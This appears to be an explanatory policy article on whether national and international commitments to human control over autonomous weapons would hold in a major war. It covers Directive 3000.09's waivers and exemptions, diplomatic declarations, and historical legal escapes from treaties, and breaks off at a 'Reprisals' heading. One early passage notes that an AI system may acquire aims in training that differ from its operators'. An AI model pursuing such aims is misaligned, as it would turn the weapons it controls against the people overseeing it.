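# Would peacetime commitments to human control over weapons survive a major war?

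## What have states promised about human control over weapons?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have used defensive versions since the 1980s to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at by hand. Better sensors and software now let armed forces use such weapons much more widely. Since 2012, some governments have promised in policies, declarations and joint statements to keep people in charge of the use of force. Human control is the general term for what they have promised, and it covers any requirement that people decide on, supervise or be able to stop a weapon's use of force.

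Most of these governments made their commitments in peacetime. A major war, meaning a long or intense war between great powers in which at least one side believes defeat would threaten its vital interests, would put those commitments under pressure they have not yet faced. How well they would hold up depends first on what the governments promised, which is less than many people suppose.

Civilians have the most immediate interest in the answer, because a weapon that picks its own targets may mistakenly attack a bus, and may repeat the mistake until somebody stops it. The US government, however, argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If two opposing forces let their weapons return fire automatically, a sensor error could grow into a battle before either government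 had decided to fight. An AI system may also acquire aims in training that differ from those of its operators, in which case every weapon it controls adds to the harm it could do. Nobody can yet rule this out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

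### Three kinds of weapon

Diplomats have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Most writers borrow their definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by how advanced the software is.

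A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar guides it to that aircraft on the last stretch. A semi-autonomous system's software may also find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as a person decides which ones to attack.

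With an autonomous weapon system, nobody makes that last choice. The crew of a Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The drone circles until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives on the source. The crew have chosen the type of target and the rough area, but they may never learn which radar the drone hit.

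Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person can watch and stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile on its own while a sailor stands ready to stop it. Military writers often say that a human is "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" with unsupervised autonomous weapons.

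Whether the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against a tank column on the road below, and autonomous when the operator sends it to find and destroy any tank of a given model in the next valley. One aircraft with the same software could do both, and the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval purposes.

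### What the directive requires

The central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the remaining text covers how the department must verify that a weapon meets this standard.

Much of that work is testing. Engineers must show that the weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and they must look for unexpected behaviour. If they change the software, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and give them a clear way to switch functions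 on and off.

The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the objectives of the mission. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Officials decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the text sets no numerical limit, so the department could tolerate more errors in wartime without changing the directive.

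Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must approve the weapon. The under secretary for policy takes part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Before fielding, they require proof that the weapon has those qualities and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected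 countermeasures change substantially. Certain defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to what press reports have often suggested. It explains that "human judgment" means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

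Suppose an officer releases two hundred drones over a stretch of sea for three hours, set to sink any landing craft they find. The officer exercises judgment once, at the start, and the drones select every target after that. This can satisfy the directive if the drones have passed their tests and the senior review, and the officer has good grounds to think the attack is lawful.

The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, and it does not apply to cyber operations or mines. Congress has added requirements to report on the directive and on autonomous weapons, but none of them obliges the Pentagon to keep a person in control. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of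 lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

### The political declaration of 2023

In November 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to try to spread similar standards abroad. States that endorse it agree that their military use of AI should comply with international law and take place within a responsible human chain of command and control. They also agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons. Personnel should train on these systems and test them for as long as the systems are in use, and safeguards should allow people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An earlier version, released in February 2023, had a clause on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons,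 but the November text omits it.

The declaration has no legal force. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and states that endorse it can withdraw at any time. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain but not China or Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current US position is less clear. The Trump administration inherited the declaration from its predecessor. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described it but gave the November 2024 count of endorsers, which is weak evidence that Washington had stopped seeking new ones.

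### The other powers and the talks in Geneva

Britain's position resembles the American one. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As in America, officials decide what is appropriate in each context. China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them narrowly, as weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve on their own beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. Russia accepts that people should remain responsible for weapons but holds that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of control. It was one of three states that voted against holding further consultations on autonomous weapons in December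 2024, when the UN General Assembly approved them by 166 to 3.

States have discussed human control over weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular arms. None of its five protocols so far covers autonomous weapons. The talks run by consensus, so in practice any one state can block a decision. About 30 countries have called for an outright ban, and many more support a binding treaty of some kind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of one halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States does not support a ban, and its officials have suggested that competitors may force it to build such weapons.

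That conference was the best chance so far to turn the talks into law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight that became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone an hour and a half later. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or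 legal status.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States together but describes them as playing different roles. By his account, Russia raised the objections on the last night, while the United States was one of two states that had whittled down the wording in earlier drafts, as it had at a meeting of experts in September. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and either government can prevent one from emerging in this forum.

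### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The clearest joint statement by the United States and China, the two strongest military powers, covers only nuclear weapons. When President Biden met President Xi in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but it is not a treaty.

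Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a longer list of results, but none on weapons of this kind. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two sides are setting up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An American report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), confirms the incident channel. Such a channel might help contain an accident between autonomous weapons, but it does not limit their use.

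A broader promise seemed to follow in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on his return that President Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes both versions. The first would cover even a single drone strike, while the second would allow machines to choose every target in a campaign that a person had begun, which is roughly what Directive 3000.09 already permits.

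The AsiaOne report relies on Bessent's remarks to CNBC and quotes no written text that could settle which he meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On this evidence, the Shenzhen meeting produced a shared sentiment, and the main source for it is Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

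Britain hopes to secure a firmer commitment in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can trust that AI is kept out of the hands of bad actors. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The proposal does not mention weapons, and no other state has yet signed up to it.

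### How much legal force the promises have

The table ranks existing commitments from most to least binding. The Manchester Compact has no row because it is still a proposal.

| Form | What exists | What it contains on human control | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The general law of war; no protocol on autonomous weapons | Duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, but no stated level of control | Each state, by the treaty's own terms |
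| Statute | Three US reporting requirements | Duties to inform Congress | Congress |
| Directive or national policy | Directive 3000.09; the British policy of 2022 | "Appropriate" judgment or involvement; in the US case also testing and senior review | The defence ministry concerned |
| Declaration | The political declaration of 2023; the US–Chinese nuclear statement of 2024 | A responsible human chain of command; human control over nuclear use | Any government that joined in it |
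| Spoken assurance | The Shenzhen understanding of 2026 | A human "involved", in some decisions or in all | The leaders who gave it |

Treaties and statutes would be the hardest commitments to discard in a war, but they don't require a person to approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. The most detailed obligations are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote for itself. The broadest promise, that humans will be involved in any military decision, comes from a television interview.

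### What it would mean for a promise to survive

A commitment can fail in wartime in several ways, some of which leave its wording unchanged. The most obvious is repeal, where a government openly withdraws the rule, as the Pentagon would if it cancelled Directive 3000.09. Historians of arms control would call this abandonment. With a waiver, the rule stays in force, but an authorised official decides that a requirement need not be met in a given case. A single waiver for an urgently needed weapon does little harm to the rule, but waivers for every new weapon would leave it with no effect.

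Officials reinterpret a commitment when they keep its wording but change what it requires. They might decide that in a fast naval battle the "appropriate" level of judgment is a single order on the first morning. In a violation, the rule keeps its meaning but someone breaks it, perhaps a unit that switches its drones to an autonomous mode without approval. The rule is still working if commanders investigate and punish the unit. If they ignore the violation and other units copy it, the violations become part of an erosion, the gradual loss of a restraint through exceptions, reinterpretation and practice, without anyone deciding to give it up.

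Every law of war has been breached, so a promise of human control can survive a major war despite some breaches. It survives if it still changes what armed forces do when complying puts them at a disadvantage, for example, if commanders hold back weapons that have not passed review or forgo attacks they could otherwise have made. A promise that remains legally in force but no longer prevents anything has not survived in this sense.

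Whether commitments survive a war also depends on which promise is being judged. If the United States fought with thousands of autonomous weapons, all properly tested and approved, it would comply with Directive 3000.09 but break the broader of Bessent's two promises on the first day.

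## How can a government set its own policy aside in a war?

Directive 3000.09, the most detailed of the existing commitments, allows the senior review of an autonomous weapon to be waived. Under paragraph 4.2, any of four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-in-command, for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon can also act less conspicuously by classing a weapon as exempt, relying on targeting software that the directive does not cover, or rewriting the directive. The rules allow all of these steps, so a government could take every one of them in a war and truthfully say that it had followed its own policy.

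### What a waiver removes

The same four officials carry out the senior reviews. All three who take part in a review must approve the weapon, so any one of them can block it, but a waiver removes that veto. If the under secretary for policy thinks a drone is too likely to hit fishing boats, the under secretary for acquisition can act alone in asking the deputy secretary for a waiver, and the US Department of Defense text does not require the deputy to hear the objection.

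The waiver covers paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the reviews, and section 4, which lists what the reviewers must check. It does not mention paragraph 1.2.a, the central rule on human judgment. It also leaves in place separate duties to test weapons realistically, have lawyers review them and use them according to the law of war. Formally, a weapon that enters service under a waiver must meet the same standard as any other.

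In practice, the waiver removes the officials best placed to check whether operators can control a weapon. If the Navy wanted to field armed drone boats in the third week of a war, three senior officials would normally have to see proof that trained operators understand the boats and can switch them off. Under a waiver, the Navy would still have to run its tests, and the Pentagon's testing office might still evaluate them, but the three officials who could have refused would no longer have to look at the results.

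The directive does not define "urgent military need", though its glossary defines plainer terms such as "operator" and "fielding". It sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to review the weapon once the emergency has passed. These gaps matter little in peacetime, when a claim of urgency stands out, but in a major war commanders could honestly claim an urgent need for almost any weapon that worked.

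### Weapons that need no waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review at all times:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

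The defensive exemptions apply only where an operator can step in and the weapon's targets are equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed ships, the wording is fairly narrow, covering only local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle themselves, such as those the Phalanx gun is designed to stop. The wording for uncrewed craft is looser and mentions neither local defence nor the speed of the attack. A navy could send a drone boat far into waters that the enemy patrols, let it fire on any vessel that threatened it, and argue that the weapon was defensive because an operator could stop it. The enemy vessel would arguably count as equipment even with a crew aboard.

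Officials must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, but they do not have to publish their reasons. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone, were going or would go through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An outsider who sees a new autonomous weapon in service is therefore unlikely to know whether the reviewers approved it, an exemption covered it or the deputy secretary waived the review.

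### Targeting software and the campaign against Iran

The directive applies only to weapons, so it leaves out much of the software that helps staff find and choose targets, even when that software influences an attack more than the missile does. The American campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, gave an idea of how much a military can rely on such tools while people still approve the strikes.

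On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement and describes an earlier demonstration by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. A team of 20 used the Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a digital map for running operations, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

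If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each is responsible for a hundred times as many. Scrutiny need not have fallen by the same factor, because some of the missing staff will have done clerical work that software does better. Still, Cooper's assurance covers who makes the decision, not how long that person has to think about it. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that other commanders distinguish AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. Under that distinction, an officer can still approve a list of targets at a rate of one every few seconds, though that may be close to letting AI control the kill chain.

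The campaign was also an easy test because Iran could hurt American forces but could not threaten the United States with the kind of defeat that defines a major war. Keeping people in the decision therefore probably caused little military disadvantage.

The Pentagon expects to rely more on this software. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, were already using Maven when the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved to give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). His office also decides on waivers, so the official responsible for speeding up the use of AI would judge whether a need was urgent enough to skip the review of an autonomous weapon.

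One remedy would be to widen the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of the decision under the rules, but it would also give a wartime government more systems for which it might want a waiver.

### Rewriting the directive

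The simplest way is to change the policy. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 directive, so the office that grants waivers can also issue a new version that makes them unnecessary. The Department of Defense must tell Congress about the change, but it needs no consent from outside the executive branch. New versions are also routine, and when the department announced the last one, it cited its own requirement to reissue directives within certain periods.

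President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update it and told him to review it every year. In a long war, officials would therefore review it each year with new evidence of what the weapons could do and new pressure to use them.

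The memorandum only roughly describes what the new text should contain. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A swarm of drones would meet that definition if a commander could monitor and recall it, even if the commander had chosen none of its targets. The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment", although it criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon could comply with the order by keeping the present standard or by replacing it with a weaker one.

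The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore still the only official evidence of what a waiver allows, and we don't know whether the next version will keep, narrow or widen the waiver.

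In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could manipulate American weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. Reviewing weapons for such weaknesses takes time, and a waiver would remove that review when the enemy was trying hardest to find those weaknesses.

Some officials describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this. If the public takes the official's version as the promise, the Pentagon could break that promise in a war without changing the directive.

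### Would a law hold better?

Congress has so far chosen to monitor waivers rather than forbid them. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the notice requirement it passed, which is now a permanent part of the US Code. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the secretary of defense must send the defence committees the reasons for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Requiring an expected duration partly makes up for the lack of a time limit on waivers, because it puts an expected end on record.

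The duty to report waivers also applies to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new version under another number. But if the Pentagon abolished the senior review, there would be nothing to waive and so nothing to report. Even when the law works as intended, the committees may not learn of a waiver until a month after the weapon is first used in combat. The law does not let them block the waiver, and the secretary may put details in a classified annex.

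Some senators want a rule about the weapons themselves. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Mark Kelly of Arizona had added a provision to the 2027 defence authorisation bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed the same text and it became law.

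A statute of this kind would be harder to discard than a directive. The deputy secretary could not waive it unless Congress had written a waiver into it, and the department could not rewrite it. Repeal would take a vote in both chambers, with members on record. That is an obstacle in peacetime, but it would be a smaller one in a major war, when members would be voting on a weapon that troops at the front were asking for.

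A statute would not do much to prevent reinterpretation either. If Congress borrowed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon would still decide what was appropriate, and American judges rarely second-guess commanders about how they fight. A law that required a person to approve each target would leave less room for interpretation, but it is also the kind of law that a military losing a war would most want Congress to lift.

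The officials setting up the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command want it to begin work by October 2027, but it needs legislation. If Congress does not legislate, they advised in a memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Using existing powers is lawful and quite different from defying a ban, so the memo is only weak evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a ban. It does suggest that officials in a hurry would look for whatever a new law still allowed.

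### Limits set by suppliers

An AI supplier can write its own limits into a contract, and the deputy secretary cannot waive them without the supplier's agreement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, and a legal battle followed.

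American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" is therefore relying on the Pentagon's own policy to keep people in control, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

NSPM-11 extended the government's position to all of national security. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

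The government has a serious argument against giving a supplier the power to switch off a targeting system in the middle of a campaign. The supplier would have a veto that no voter gave it, and an enemy might try to exploit it by threatening the company or breaking into its network. Elected leaders and the officers under them are also accountable for a war in a way that a company is not.

On the other hand, a developer may know better than any official how its model fails. Its refusal is also one of the few checks on autonomous weapons that does not depend on the Pentagon restraining itself. But this check is fragile, because the memorandum tells agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, and one company's refusal would have little effect if its competitors agreed to the work. The government was also willing to coerce a leading American developer when there was no major war,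 and it would have stronger reasons to do so during one.

### The case for a controlled exit

Even so, a rule may last longer if it allows waivers. A brigade about to be overrun might have a stock of attack drones that have not finished their senior review. If the rule allows no exceptions, the commander must either lose soldiers or break it. Most commanders would break it, some would hide that they had, and the next breach would come more easily. With a waiver, a civilian official takes responsibility for one type of drone, Congress receives a record of the decision, and the rule still applies to every other weapon. Treaties often have exit clauses for much the same reason.

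The power to waive a rule in an emergency can also make the rule stricter the rest of the time. Generals who fear that a rule will constrain them in a crisis have good reason to demand one that is weak even in normal times, but they may accept a demanding review if they know that someone can waive it.

This defence works only if the waiver stays narrow, and paragraph 4.2 does little to keep it narrow. NSPM-11 has a better model in its rules on suppliers. An agency that wants to keep working with a company it should have dropped may do so for no more than a year, with extra oversight, and the head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The White House has put tighter limits on buying software from an uncooperative company than the 2023 directive puts on fielding an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed. If the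 Pentagon applied the same one-year limit to weapons, the deputy secretary might still renew every waiver for as long as a war lasted, but would have to decide each time that the need was still urgent. If a renewal took the form of a new waiver, Congress would also receive a new notice with the reasons.

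## Which legal grounds have states used to leave restraints in wartime?

A defence ministry can waive or rewrite its own policy, but a government needs a legal argument to set aside a treaty. Lawyers have argued that a treaty did not apply to the war in question, that an enemy's breach had ended it, that military necessity overrode the law, or that breaking a rule was a fair response to the enemy's crimes. Later treaties ruled out using most of these arguments against rules that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians. More of them can still be used against limits on weapons, such as a promise of human control.

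### Treaties that applied only if everyone had joined

The main treaty on land warfare before the First World War was Hague Convention IV, *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907). Its rules cover prisoners, bombardment and occupied territory, among other things. Under Article 2, they apply between the parties, but "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention", a condition lawyers call a general participation clause. The clause spared a state from having to obey the rules while fighting an alliance with a member not bound by them.

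The drawback was that one small state could release every country in the war from the rules. Suppose Germany and France had both ratified the convention and were at war. Each would owe the other's prisoners humane treatment. If Montenegro then joined the French side without having ratified, the convention would no longer apply, even between Germany and France, and even if Montenegrin and German soldiers never fought each other.

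The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party to it, and in 1914 Montenegro and Serbia had signed but not ratified it. The 1899 version stayed in force for states that had not ratified the new one, which filled part of the gap. The 1906 Geneva Convention on the wounded had a similar clause, and because Montenegro was not a party, the convention strictly bound none of the belligerents. None of them used this as an excuse, and they generally honoured the convention.

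Some forces even obeyed older rules that may not have bound them. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive and incendiary projectiles, but it also had a participation clause, and several belligerents had never joined. *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, a personal essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how pilots found incendiary rounds very effective against observation balloons. German pilots carried written orders to fire them only at balloons, never at aircraft. British and French pilots asked for similar papers because they feared execution if captured with such ammunition.

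Germany rejected the 1907 convention that protected mail, fishing boats and captured merchant crews at sea. According to *A treatise on the law of prize*, the German government told the Siamese legation in Berlin that the convention did not apply to the war. A wartime prize court, which rules on captured ships, later held that agreements must be reciprocal and that Germany could not claim the benefit of rules it had rejected.

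In the Second World War the US Army told its soldiers that it would observe the main conventions even though they did not bind every enemy state. It made an exception for a 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, which would have restricted bombing from the air. The army said that this declaration, which had its own participation clause, was not binding and that it would not observe it.

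After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg argued that Hague Convention IV had never applied, because one of its clauses required all belligerents to be parties and several were not. The judges did not need to rule on the clause, because they found that by 1939 the convention's rules had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

By then, diplomats had removed the clause from newer treaties. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1929, if one belligerent is not a party, the others remain bound towards each other. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, so that treaty obliged Germany to protect British prisoners but not Soviet ones. The 1949 conventions kept this rule and added that the parties must also apply the conventions towards an outsider that accepts and applies them. An outsider can therefore no longer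 release the other belligerents from their obligations to each other, although it may still get less protection itself.

### Bans that end when an enemy breaks them

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but does not stop states from making or storing them. Its parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this wording makes the protocol a contract. A party may use gas in response to a gas attack, and it has no obligations under the protocol toward an enemy that never joined.

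Many governments stated this explicitly in a reciprocity reservation, a condition they attached on joining that ends their duty towards an enemy that breaks the rule or is not a party. Under the usual wording, a state is also released if its enemy's allies use gas. Under Israel's reservation, printed in the United Nations' *Recueil des Traités* (1971), the protocol shall in such a case "ipso facto cease to be binding". The release is automatic, so Israel would not have to warn the enemy first or keep its reply in proportion. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the reservations and the contractual wording turned the protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

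A promise not to use gas first can still restrain a state, because each side knows that using it would free the other to respond with gas. The promise also gives each side a reason to keep gas ready. Germany and the Western Allies both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use them against each other in battle, though the Geneva Protocol was only one of several reasons.

Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, including Britain, France and Russia. Zanders attributes this to two later treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in which each state promises "never under any circumstances" to use these weapons, whatever its enemy does. An older NTI list names Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh and Cambodia as still having reservations. All five have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they could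 no longer lawfully use gas in reply. Israel has signed that convention but not ratified it, so its reservation matters more.

A reciprocity reservation would probably work less well for autonomous weapons than for gas. Doctors can recognise the symptoms of gas, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that an operator steered. A government could sincerely but mistakenly believe that its enemy had broken the rule, and release itself from it.

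### Necessity inside a rule and against it

In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued a code of conduct drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. It defined military necessity as the need for measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the laws and usages of war. A commander could not claim necessity for burning a village in revenge, because it was not indispensable, or for poisoning a well, which was unlawful however useful it might be.

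Lieber's code itself made exceptions for some emergencies. It let a commander order his troops to take no prisoners if his own survival made it impossible to keep them. By 1907 states had removed that exception, and Hague Convention IV forbids declaring that no quarter will be given.

In the same article, the drafters included an exception for necessity in some rules but not others. The article prohibits destroying enemy property unless the "necessities of war" imperatively demand it, so an officer who blows up a bridge to stop an advance can plead necessity under the rule. An officer who uses poison cannot, because the article prohibits it outright. The Pentagon's waiver for "urgent military need" is like the property exception, because the directive itself provides for it.

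Some German jurists went further with the doctrine of Kriegsraison, which held that extreme military necessity overrides all the laws of war, including rules that mention no exception. The strongest argument for it was that no government had agreed to let its country perish for the sake of a treaty. On this view, armies facing destruction would break the rules anyway, and it would be more honest to acknowledge this in the law.

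Critics saw that the exception would override every rule, since the army concerned would decide for itself whether it faced an emergency. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, quotes Percy Bordwell's 1908 warning that a liberal reading of the doctrine "would soon usurp the place of the laws of war altogether". Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, said in 1921 that either the doctrine or international law had to be abandoned. The drafters of the 1907 rules had already allowed for military needs. Their preamble refers to reducing the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit", so a commander who pleads necessity against one of the rules is invoking a need that the rule already takes into account.

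American military tribunals at Nuremberg rejected Kriegsraison after 1945. *The Hostages Trial* reports the case against Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German officers, who were charged mainly over so-called reprisal killings of civilians in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. The defendants said necessity had justified the killings. The judges answered that necessity permits force only "subject to the laws of war", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). They did accept a plea of necessity from one defendant, General Lothar Rendulic, who had laid waste to northern Norway because he wrongly but honestly expected a Soviet advance. The rule protecting property, unlike the rules against murder, made an exception for necessity.

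Managers of the arms maker Krupp argued more broadly that the Hague rules did not apply in "total war". The Nuernberg Military Tribunal said this doctrine "must be emphatically rejected". It reasoned that the rules were written for the emergency of war, and that letting a belligerent ignore them whenever it thought its situation critical would "abrogate the laws and customs of war entirely" (reproduced in the ICRC's casebook).

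The rejection was not quite complete. In the trial of managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal refused to excuse plunder but accepted that a practice can change the law once it has the general agreement of states. The tribunal also admitted to "many areas of grave uncertainty". In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Governments can still cite that opinion to argue that necessity justifies a new weapon.

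### Reprisals

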